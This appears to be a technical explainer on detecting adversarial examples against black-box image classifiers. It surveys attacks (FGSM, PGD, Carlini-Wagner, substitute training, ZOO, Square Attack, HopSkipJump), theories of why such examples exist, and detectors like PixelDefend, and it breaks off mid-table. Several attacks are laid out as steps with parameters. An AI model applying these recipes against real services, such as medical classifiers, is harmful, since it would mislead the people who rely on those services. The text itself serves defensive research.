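# Detecting adversarial examples against black-box image classifiers

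## Adversarial examples and the task of detecting them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. A detector is a procedure that accepts an input or flags it as possibly adversarial before anyone acts on the label. Access to the classifier's internals gives a defender much more information to use, but many defenders don't have it. A company that rents a classifier from a vendor, for example, gets only labels, perhaps with probabilities. It has to treat the classifier as a black box, with no access to the weights, gradients or activations (the numbers that a network's inner layers compute for a given input).

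### What a classifier computes

A computer represents a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. Colour images need three numbers per pixel. Research in this field often uses three image datasets: MNIST, handwritten digits of 784 pixels each; CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers each; and ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 150,000 numbers each.

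The classifier takes this list, $x$, and computes one score per class, the logit $Z(x)_i$. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. Every step from pixels to logits is differentiable almost everywhere, so anyone who has the weights can compute how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower each logit.

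Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define an adversarial example as an input close to a valid image $x$ to which the classifier gives a label other than the correct one, $y$. With a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ to pin down "close", the conditions on the altered image $x'$ are:

$$C(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

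This is the untargeted version. In a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular wrong label $t$, so the first condition becomes $C(x') = t$. The subscript $p$ says how to measure the change:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, however much they differ.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

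The norms can give very different sizes for the same change. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 produces a change with an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1, an $L_2$ size of 2.8 and an $L_0$ size of 784. Flipping one pixel from black to white produces a change of size 1 in all three norms. Carlini and Wagner point out that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly. A budget means little without its norm and dataset.

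Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Battista Biggio and colleagues found the phenomenon independently in the same year. Szegedy's team used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to look for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, labelled a set of quite different photographs "ostrich" after such changes. This is strange because random noise does much less harm. A classifier still got 51% of MNIST digits right under noise heavy enough to leave them hardly readable, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The examples also showed transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Digits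 altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in a network with layers of 100, while somewhat larger random noise caused none.

### How attackers make them

The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a method that needs a single gradient, and it is easiest to derive on a linear model. Let the score be $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, with a positive score meaning one class and a negative score the other. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ and may move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The score then changes by

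$$w^\top \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$, which makes it $\varepsilon |w_i|$. So the perturbation that raises the score most is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and if the average absolute weight is $m$ over $n$ pixels, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.05$, the change is $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 3.92$. To lower the score instead, the attacker reverses every sign. An image with a score of 2 then drops to −1.92, and a logistic model's confidence falls from 88% to 13%.

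Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude and the attacker picks each sign by coin toss, the typical change is 0.14, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{784} = 28$. The effect of an adversarial perturbation grows with the number of pixels while its $L_\infty$ size stays fixed. This assumes that the weights don't shrink as the input grows.

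A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss $J$, the quantity that training drives down, is roughly $J(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x J$. The same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack to raise a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so high confidence does not show that an image is clean.

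FGSM relies on the gradient at one point for the whole length of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps checking. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
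3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or outside the valid range, back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, and if the attack fails, start again from another random point.

For MNIST, they took 40 steps of 0.01 under a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they used a budget of 8, with 7 steps of 2 during training and 20 in their hardest test. A CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better. This is partly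 why PGD has been the usual benchmark for defences.

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and doing as much damage as possible inside it, their attack looks for the smallest change that produces the target label $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The function $f$ measures how far the target class's logit is below the largest other logit. Once the target's logit is the larger by a margin of $\kappa$, $f$ stops falling and the attacker can only reduce the size of the change. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value by binary search. A change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use an ordinary optimiser.

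The attack uses logits because probabilities are nearly flat around a confidently classified image. For one objective built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, and no single value of $c$ suits both. Their attack succeeded on every image against networks protected by defensive distillation (retraining a network on its own softened probabilities), a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On one ImageNet network, they could cause errors by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. An attacker can raise $\kappa$ to make the network more confident in the wrong label, with a slightly larger change to the image, so looking for low-confidence predictions is of little use in detecting these examples.

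All of these attacks need gradients, so the attacker must have either access to the target classifier's weights or a substitute model whose adversarial examples transfer to the target. Other attacks only need to query the target.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that the field still has no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples. This matters in practice because each proposed explanation implies something different about what a detector could find.

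Goodfellow and colleagues generalised from the arithmetic above. They argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since designers choose nearly linear components for ease of training. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. On the linear account, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a direction that harms one harms the rest. To test this, they gave a plain softmax classifier the adversarial examples they had made for a maxout network. Where both were wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for a radial-basis-function network, a much less linear model. Carlini and Wagner add that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line on the way from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.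 However, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, built an algorithm that cuts a line through the input space into the exact segments on which a network is linear, and used it to reject a core assumption of the linear account on several networks. The two findings can both be true, since a path made of many short straight pieces may still follow a straight trend, but "linear" would then describe only the trend.

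A different idea is that the perturbations carry real information. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call any function $f$ of the image a feature. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$, and robust if some positive correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget. They claim that natural images are full of useful but non-robust features, which people don't notice and classifiers rely on. To test this, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image towards a random class and relabelled it with that class, so that to a human the whole set looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on this set scored 63.3% on ordinary test images, where guessing would give 10%. When they shifted the classes by a fixed rule instead,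 so that every visible feature was associated with the wrong label, the score was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the classes. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. Natural images fill only a thin, low-dimensional sheet (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel values. They propose that early in training, the boundary between classes moves until it lies almost flat against this sheet, and then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. On this account, the boundary is a tiny distance from every image, in a direction perpendicular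 to the sheet, where there are no natural images. To test this, they approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and split PGD perturbations into a part along the sheet and a part pointing off it. In the examples they show, the off-sheet part looked like noise and caused nearly all of the adversarial effect. The part along the sheet looked meaningful (it opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2) but barely changed the logits. Their model can also explain the mislabelled-images experiment, so that experiment doesn't decide between the two accounts, which they call complementary. They leave open the question of why adversarial examples transfer.

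More recently, some researchers have explored superposition as a possible cause of adversarial vulnerability. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so an attacker can change one feature a lot by changing many overlapping features a little. Gorton and Lewis found in toy models, with 100 features represented in 20 units, that more superposition led to more vulnerability and that training against attacks reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, they could show only that training against attacks reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that superposition was sufficient to create vulnerability in synthetic settings (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

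The best evidence for telling some of these apart comes from Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested whether the adversarial example also shifted the output of those four. If it did, the attack had probably used features of the data. If it didn't, the attack had found what they call an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to one set of weights. Both occur on CIFAR-10, but bugs become less common as the perturbation budget grows. About 64% of successful attacks barely moved the other networks' output at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, compared with about 40% at 3/255, about 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

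The fragile-features account therefore seems about right for attacks of the size used in most experiments, but incomplete for the faintest ones. This is a problem for detecting attacks by checking a second model's prediction. The second model should disagree with the first when an attack exploits a bug in the first, but it will make the same mistake if it learned the same fragile features. However, the four extra networks here were near-copies, and a much simpler model may not share those features at all.

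Crawford and colleagues also compared ordinary PGD examples with examples built not to transfer. Under the small rotations, crops, flips and colour shifts used in training, the ordinary examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of the non-transferring examples reverted to the correct label. A detector that checks whether labels change under such transformations would therefore do well against the non-transferring examples and poorly against the ordinary ones.

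### Detecting an attack, and measuring how well it works

A defender can respond in two broad ways. One is to make the classifier robust, so that it labels the altered image correctly. Mądry and colleagues do this by adversarial training, which means choosing weights that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation an attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

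Adversarial training runs PGD on the training images throughout training and trains the network on the altered images. It takes a lot of computation and is only partly successful. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its worst result was 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

The other response is detection, which leaves the classifier unchanged. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, describe a detector as a second predictor that outputs 1 for a tampered input and 0 otherwise. They call this approach reactive and consider it usually easier than proactive methods, which recover the correct label. A detector only has to flag an image, not label it correctly, so somebody must still decide whether to reject the image, send it to a person or try again.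 A defender who can't retrain the classifier may only be able to use detection.

Most detectors compute a suspicion score $d(x)$ and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags (failed attacks don't count, because the classifier got those right). The false positive rate is the share of unaltered images that it flags. Lowering $\tau$ raises both. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as $\tau$ varies. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a random adversarial example gets a higher score than a random clean image, ignoring ties. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but much of the area comes from false positive rates too high for practical use.

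How low the rate has to be depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that attackers have tampered with 1 image in 10,000, and that a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, which would look respectable in a paper. Of a million images, 100 are adversarial and the detector catches 95. The other 999,900 are clean, and it flags 49,995 of them. That is about 500 false alarms for each true one (526, to be exact), and someone who checks the flagged images will find an attack in roughly 0.2% of them. In general, with a share $p$ of images under attack,

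$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{\text{false positive rate} \times (1-p)}{\text{detection rate} \times p}$$

Catching every attack would barely help, since there would still be 500 false alarms for each true one. Lowering the false positive rate would help more, but it would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 before true alarms matched false ones. The figure of 1 adversarial image in 10,000 is only an assumption, and the ratio is lower for a service under heavy attack. If 1 image in 100 is adversarial, the same detector raises about five false alarms for each true one. Experimenters often test on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, which hides the problem.

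The detection rate also depends on the attack. A detector may catch nearly all FGSM images but miss most of those from a Carlini-Wagner attack. Either rate may fall sharply against an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it as well as to fool the classifier.

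## What a black box hides from the attacker and from the defender

"Black box" can mean that the attacker lacks access to the model's internals or that the defender does. In papers on "black-box attacks", it means only that the attacker lacks access. Suppose the defender is a clinic that rents a skin-lesion classifier from a vendor and sees only its labels. An attacker with an ordinary customer account sees as much as the clinic does. A dishonest employee of the vendor sees far more, and so might an outsider if the vendor built its product on a network that anyone can download. When the vendor is the defender, it can read every activation, while most of its attackers see only outputs.

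| Access | What the party gets | What an attacker can do with it | What a defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | The top class for any image it sends | Train a substitute, or trace the boundary between classes | Check whether the label survives small alterations or matches a surrogate's |
| Scores | A probability for every class | Estimate gradients, or try random changes and keep the ones that help | Measure how far the probabilities move |
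| Activations and gradients | Everything the network computes | Run FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner directly | Look for odd patterns in the inner layers |
| Retraining | Control over the weights | Corrupt the training itself, which is a different kind of attack | Train against attacks, or add an output class for tampered images |

Hiding the weights makes an attack more expensive, but attackers have found ways round it at both of the lower levels of access.

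### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers using nothing but labels. They trained their own network to imitate the target, made adversarial examples for the imitation, whose gradients they could compute, and relied on transfer. For handwritten digits, the procedure went like this:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind. In one version, the researchers drew ten of each digit on a laptop trackpad, 100 in all.
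2. Choose an architecture for the substitute $F$. Any network suited to images will do, and the exact layers matter little.
3. Send every image to the target and record the label $\tilde O(x)$.
4. Train $F$ on those labels.
5. Make a new image from each old one, add the new ones to the set, and go back to step 3.

In step 5, the attacker moves each image a short way in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for the recorded label:

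$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\tilde O(x)}(x)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, six rounds of doubling turned 100 drawings into 6,400 labelled images. A substitute trained on random noise images learned nothing useful, so the choice of direction matters.

The target was a classifier that an online service, MetaMind, had trained automatically on MNIST. The substitute had only 67% accuracy, yet 78.72% of the FGSM images made for it also fooled MetaMind's classifier. Starting from 150 real MNIST digits raised that rate to 84.24%. With 800 queries, the rate reached 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. All these figures are for $\varepsilon = 0.3$, almost a third of the range from black to white, and digits are an easy case. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had much less success with the same method on their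 own MNIST network. It fooled the network 40.6% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and only 7.48% of the time when they wanted a particular wrong label. They considered the method impractical for ImageNet.

An attack through a substitute can work better than one that uses the target's own gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and then attacked it at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. FGSM succeeded 10.12% of the time with the network's own gradients and 38.54% of the time with a substitute's. Training had flattened the gradients near the training images, which weakened the direct attack, but it hadn't moved the class boundaries far enough away to stop the substitute attack. This effect is known as gradient masking. Training at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ instead did protect the network, reducing the substitute attack's success rate to 1.31%.

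### Measuring the gradient from scores

An attacker who can see probabilities doesn't need a substitute. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is the Carlini-Wagner attack with measurements in place of gradients. The attacker raises one pixel value by a tiny amount $h$ and queries the classifier, then lowers it by $h$ and queries again. The slope of the objective $f$ for that pixel value is about

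$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. With $h = 0.0001$, if the two answers give $f = 2.0003$ and $f = 1.9999$, the slope is 2. The logits are hidden, so Chen and colleagues rewrote $f$ with the logarithms of the probabilities, which stops one dominant class from swamping the rest.

Estimating the gradient takes two queries per pixel value. For the ImageNet network Inception-v3, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack can need hundreds of gradients. The attack therefore updated only 128 values at a time and searched for a coarse 32-by-32 perturbation, which was enlarged to fit the image. This fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images, with up to 192,000 slope estimates, or 384,000 queries, per image. Getting the network to classify a bagel as a "grand piano" took 20,000 rounds, or about 5 million queries.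 A service that accepts only ordinary 8-bit images would also round away most changes of 0.0001, since neighbouring brightness levels are 0.004 apart.

### Random search

The way to cut the cost turned out to be to stop estimating gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random in every colour channel. Then the attacker picks a random square, sets the change inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ for each channel, and queries the classifier. The test is the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

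$$L(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x')$$

The attacker keeps the square if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. The attack ends once the margin is negative, because the label is then wrong. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, about 50 pixels a side on a 224-pixel photograph, and shrink on a fixed schedule.

Squares work well because the filters in a convolutional network cover small square patches, and a solid block fills more of those patches than the same number of scattered pixels. On ResNet-50, scattered pixels with random signs needed 401 queries on average and squares needed 73. Squares needed an average of 197 queries against Inception-v3 and 31 against VGG-16, an older network. The median for VGG-16 was 1, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half the images on which the attack succeeded. These figures cover only successful attacks, but the highest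 failure rate was 0.3%. The budget was $\varepsilon = 0.05$, nearly 13 brightness levels out of 255, and a smaller one would require more queries.

Square Attack, which needs no access to gradients, also works despite gradient masking. On one of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, with an $L_2$ budget of 2.0, it reduced accuracy to 16.7%, compared with 59.8% for PGD with 100 restarts.

Recent papers report similar numbers. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while attacks that see only labels need thousands. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that Square Attack succeeded on all 100 images selected from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though it changed the images more than a slower method did. In *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures*, Shankar, Dogga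 and Cohen (2026) gave Square Attack 1,000 queries per image, and a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 82.52% to 28.79% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. PGD lowered it only slightly further, to 26.60%. Both attacks were probably weaker in that study than they should have been, because the MNIST networks kept more than 82% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, where even FGSM usually ruins an undefended network's accuracy.

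Whoever runs the service can slow such searches. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one defence that adds noise to each incoming image and another that adds noise to the outputs, both meant to raise the number of queries an attacker needs. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as failed when it runs out of its query budget, so by that definition a defence only has to delay the attack until then. Either kind of noise can be added without changing the weights, even by a firm that resells a rented classifier, but neither identifies which images are adversarial.

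### Following the boundary with labels alone

A service could return only the top label. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, write that cloud vision services and biometric systems often do just that. The attacker then gets no sign of progress until the label flips, so the useful information is all at the boundary between classes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, exploit this as follows:

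1. Start from an image that already has a wrong label, for instance the original with enough random noise mixed in. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class.
2. Search by halves along the line between this image and the original until the two sides of the boundary are very close together. Stay on the wrong-label side.
3. Estimate which way the boundary faces, by nudging the image in many random directions and seeing which nudges keep the wrong label.
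4. Step away from the boundary in the estimated direction, halving the step until the label is still wrong.
5. Search by halves back towards the original, and repeat from step 3.

For step 3, let $\phi$ be $+1$ if the label is still wrong and $-1$ if it isn't. With $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and a small nudge $\delta$, the estimate is

$$\widetilde{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

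At the boundary, about half the nudges keep the wrong label. Adding those directions and subtracting the others cancels most of the randomness and leaves a direction roughly perpendicular to the boundary. In practice the search never stops exactly on the boundary, so one answer is more common than the other, and the attack subtracts the average of $\phi$ to reduce noise in the estimate. This step uses most of the queries. It starts with 100 nudges and uses more each round, whereas the paper's settings for an $L_2$ attack on CIFAR-10 imply only about 18 queries per binary search.

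On a CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump's median change to the image was 0.56 in $L_2$ after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000. Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method, was still at 2.78 after 1,000. ImageNet took more queries. The untargeted version of HopSkipJump needed 10,000 to 15,000 to get as close to the original image as attacks with full access, and this comparison favors HopSkipJump because the full-access figures were for targeted attacks. The targeted version had not got that close after 25,000. But Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 15,000 queries would take a little over eight minutes.

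Newer label-only attacks use queries more efficiently. Xu and colleagues look for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, and carry momentum over from earlier steps. They report better query efficiency than 13 other methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses targeted attacks, where finding any direction that leads to the target class takes a large share of the queries. It builds directions from a real image of the target class, keeping only whether each pixel is brighter or darker than in the original. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class, compared with 0.5% of directions made from an unrelated image. Because most candidates still fail, the attacker makes a varied batch and tests each with one query. With budgets of 500 to 5,000 queries, this method had the highest success rate of the six attacks compared.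 Withholding scores therefore still forces the attacker to make more queries, but perhaps thousands rather than tens of thousands.

### A medical case

*Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* (Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska, ICCV workshop, 2025) tested skin-image classifiers against three kinds of noise: uniform random noise, noise under a Gaussian mask, and noise confined to an anatomical region that a segmentation model had outlined. Accuracy fell by up to 23.75%. The F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by up to 50%.

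These attacks are much cruder than Square or HopSkipJump, and a guided search would probably do more damage to the same classifiers. The result also partly reflects ordinary fragility to noise, which a bad camera adds too. *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable to physical camera-based adversarial attacks* comes closer to real use. The researchers attacked three phone apps by putting transparent stickers on the camera, without access to the models inside.

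### Why a defender without access has a harder job

An attacker can send thousands of queries about one image and needs only one of them to work. The defender has to judge each image as it arrives, without a correct label to check the classifier's answer against. It also doesn't have the original image, so it can't measure how much the attacker changed it.

Measuring the change might not help much anyway. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 255 changes it by 0.22 in $L_2$, more than HopSkipJump's median of 0.13 after 20,000 queries. Ordinary differences in lighting are far bigger. An adversarial perturbation is distinguished by its direction relative to the classifier's boundaries, which a defender without gradients can't compute. Chen and colleagues point out that detectors depend on adversarial and clean images having clearly different distributions, an assumption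 that Carlini and Wagner put in doubt by getting past ten detectors.

The classifier's confidence only sometimes helps a defender detect an attack. Query attacks often stop just past the decision boundary, where the top class scores barely higher than the next. In ZOO's "grand piano" example, the top class had a probability of little more than 0.6%, and a defender who saw the scores could have flagged it. However, an attacker who expects this check can require a wider margin, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The check also requires access to the scores, so a defender who sees only labels can't use it.

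Attacks also leave very different traces in the image. Square Attack leaves stripes and blocks, ZOO can leave an enlarged coarse pattern, and FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount. A detector trained to recognise one of these may miss the others, and nobody can train it on an attack that doesn't exist yet. A black box makes training harder because the defender can't use its gradients to generate examples and must query it instead. Generating 10,000 images would take 730,000 calls to the vendor with Square Attack, at 73 queries each, and 100 million with HopSkipJump, at 10,000 queries each. Examples made on another network avoid these calls, but they may not fool this classifier.

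The defender also can't see the classifier's activations. A CIFAR-10 classifier gives them only ten numbers per image, or a single label, instead of the many thousands of values that its inner layers compute. Nor can they retrain the classifier to make it more robust or to correct a weakness they discover. The vendor can also update the classifier without notice, and thresholds set for the old version may no longer fit.

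This narrows the choice of detector. The clinic in the opening example can't add an output class for tampered images, which requires retraining the model, or use a detector that reads inner layers, which requires access to activations. If the model returns scores, the clinic can still alter an image slightly and measure how much the probabilities change, or cover parts of the image one at a time to find which ones the prediction depends on. If the model returns only labels, the clinic can run rougher versions of both tests, and it pays for every extra query.

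Some detectors don't need the classifier's answers. One kind measures how unusual an image's pixels are compared with those of clean images. Another looks for runs of similar queries, but this works only if the attacker's queries pass through the defender's system. It misses an attacker who queries the vendor's classifier from a separate account or makes the image using a substitute model.

A defender can also train a surrogate from labels alone, much as Papernot and colleagues did as attackers. They needed a substitute with gradients, whereas a defender can choose a model that people can read. Biczyk and Wawrowski (2023), in *Towards automated detection of adversarial attacks on tabular data*, built a detector of this type for spreadsheet-like data, and they acknowledge that it assumes their surrogate can replicate the classifier. That assumption may not hold when the two models are very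 different. In the basic version of Papernot's method, a neural substitute gave the same label as a neural target on 78.01% of test digits, but matched a decision tree on only 62.75%. The defender would instead be training a tree to imitate a network, with the advantage of using as many ordinary images as they can get labelled.

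## Detectors that measure how unusual an image is

A defender can look for attacks without querying the classifier. If adversarial images differ statistically from clean ones, the defender can build a statistical model of clean images and use the suspicion score $d(x)$ to measure how badly a new image fits it. The defender needs only clean images to choose the threshold $\tau$. If 1% of held-out clean images score above $\tau$, the false positive rate will be about 1%, provided that later clean images resemble the held-out ones. The detection rate is harder to predict, because it depends on how far an attack moves the score.

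Some of these methods model the image itself, so a clinic that rents its classifier can use them. Others model the classifier's activations, which usually only the vendor can read.

### Early statistical tests

In 2017, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues used a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. A standard measure for such a test is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a set $A$ of suspicious images and a set $B$ of clean ones, it is

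$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

where $k$ is a similarity between two images and the bar means an average over pairs. The result is near zero when images in $A$ resemble those in $B$ as closely as they resemble each other. Grosse's team found that adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution. However, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, point out that the test needs a large number of suspicious inputs at once. It might tell the clinic that something is wrong with a day's uploads, but not which upload to reject.

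Other early detectors used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Clean data barely vary along the last few directions, so a large value there is suspicious. The method works on pixels or activations. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) mentions one example, a cascade detector by Li and Li, which the clinic can't use because it needs activations. Carlini and Wagner later found ways to evade both kinds of detector.

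### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues found a way to test one image at a time. They used PixelCNN, a neural network that estimates how probable an image is by predicting each pixel value from the ones before it, row by row:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

An image's probability is the product of thousands of factors, so small changes compound. If a perturbation makes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image 1% less probable, the probability of the whole image falls by a factor of about 26 trillion.

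The raw probability means little by itself, so PixelDefend ranks it against the $N$ training images. If $T$ of them are no more probable than the new image, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are at least as improbable as the new image, its p-value is 0.01. Flagging every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less should give a false positive rate of about 5%, and the p-values of clean CIFAR-10 test images were indeed spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

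Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN only on clean images, so every attack in their tests was new to it. They attacked a ResNet with perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Detection worked especially well against FGSM and BIM (the basic iterative method, similar to PGD without the random start). It was weaker against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary, because both attacks make smaller changes. PixelDefend therefore generalises across attacks, but it is less effective against smaller perturbations.

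It also flags harmless noise. Images with random changes of up to 8 levels also got low p-values, although the ResNet still classified 87% of them correctly, compared with 92% of clean images and none of the BIM images. A clinic with a new, noisier camera might get many false alarms.

PixelDefend also repairs images before classification, changing each pixel slightly to make the image more probable. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* compares PixelDefend with MagNet, an earlier defence that used separate models to detect and repair images. The repair step raised the ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. But repaired Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images were barely distinguishable from clean ones, which revealed a weakness of the detector. Song and colleagues note that PixelCNN easily detects changes that make an image less probable but not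 changes that make it more probable.

An attacker can evade this kind of detector by making the image more probable under PixelCNN while still fooling the classifier. Song and colleagues thought it would be hard to do both, since the two models have separate parameters, and their own attack on the repair step failed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports a successful attack on the detector. PixelCNN gave ordinary PGD images clearly lower probabilities than natural images, but when the attack optimised for both goals, the adversarial images were more probable than the originals.

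### FeatureLens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, replaced the large generative model with 51 numbers that anyone can compute from an image:

| Type | Number of features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 9 | Shares of energy in the low, middle and high frequencies; concentration and average strength of the high frequencies; entropy, skewness, kurtosis and contrast of the spectrum |
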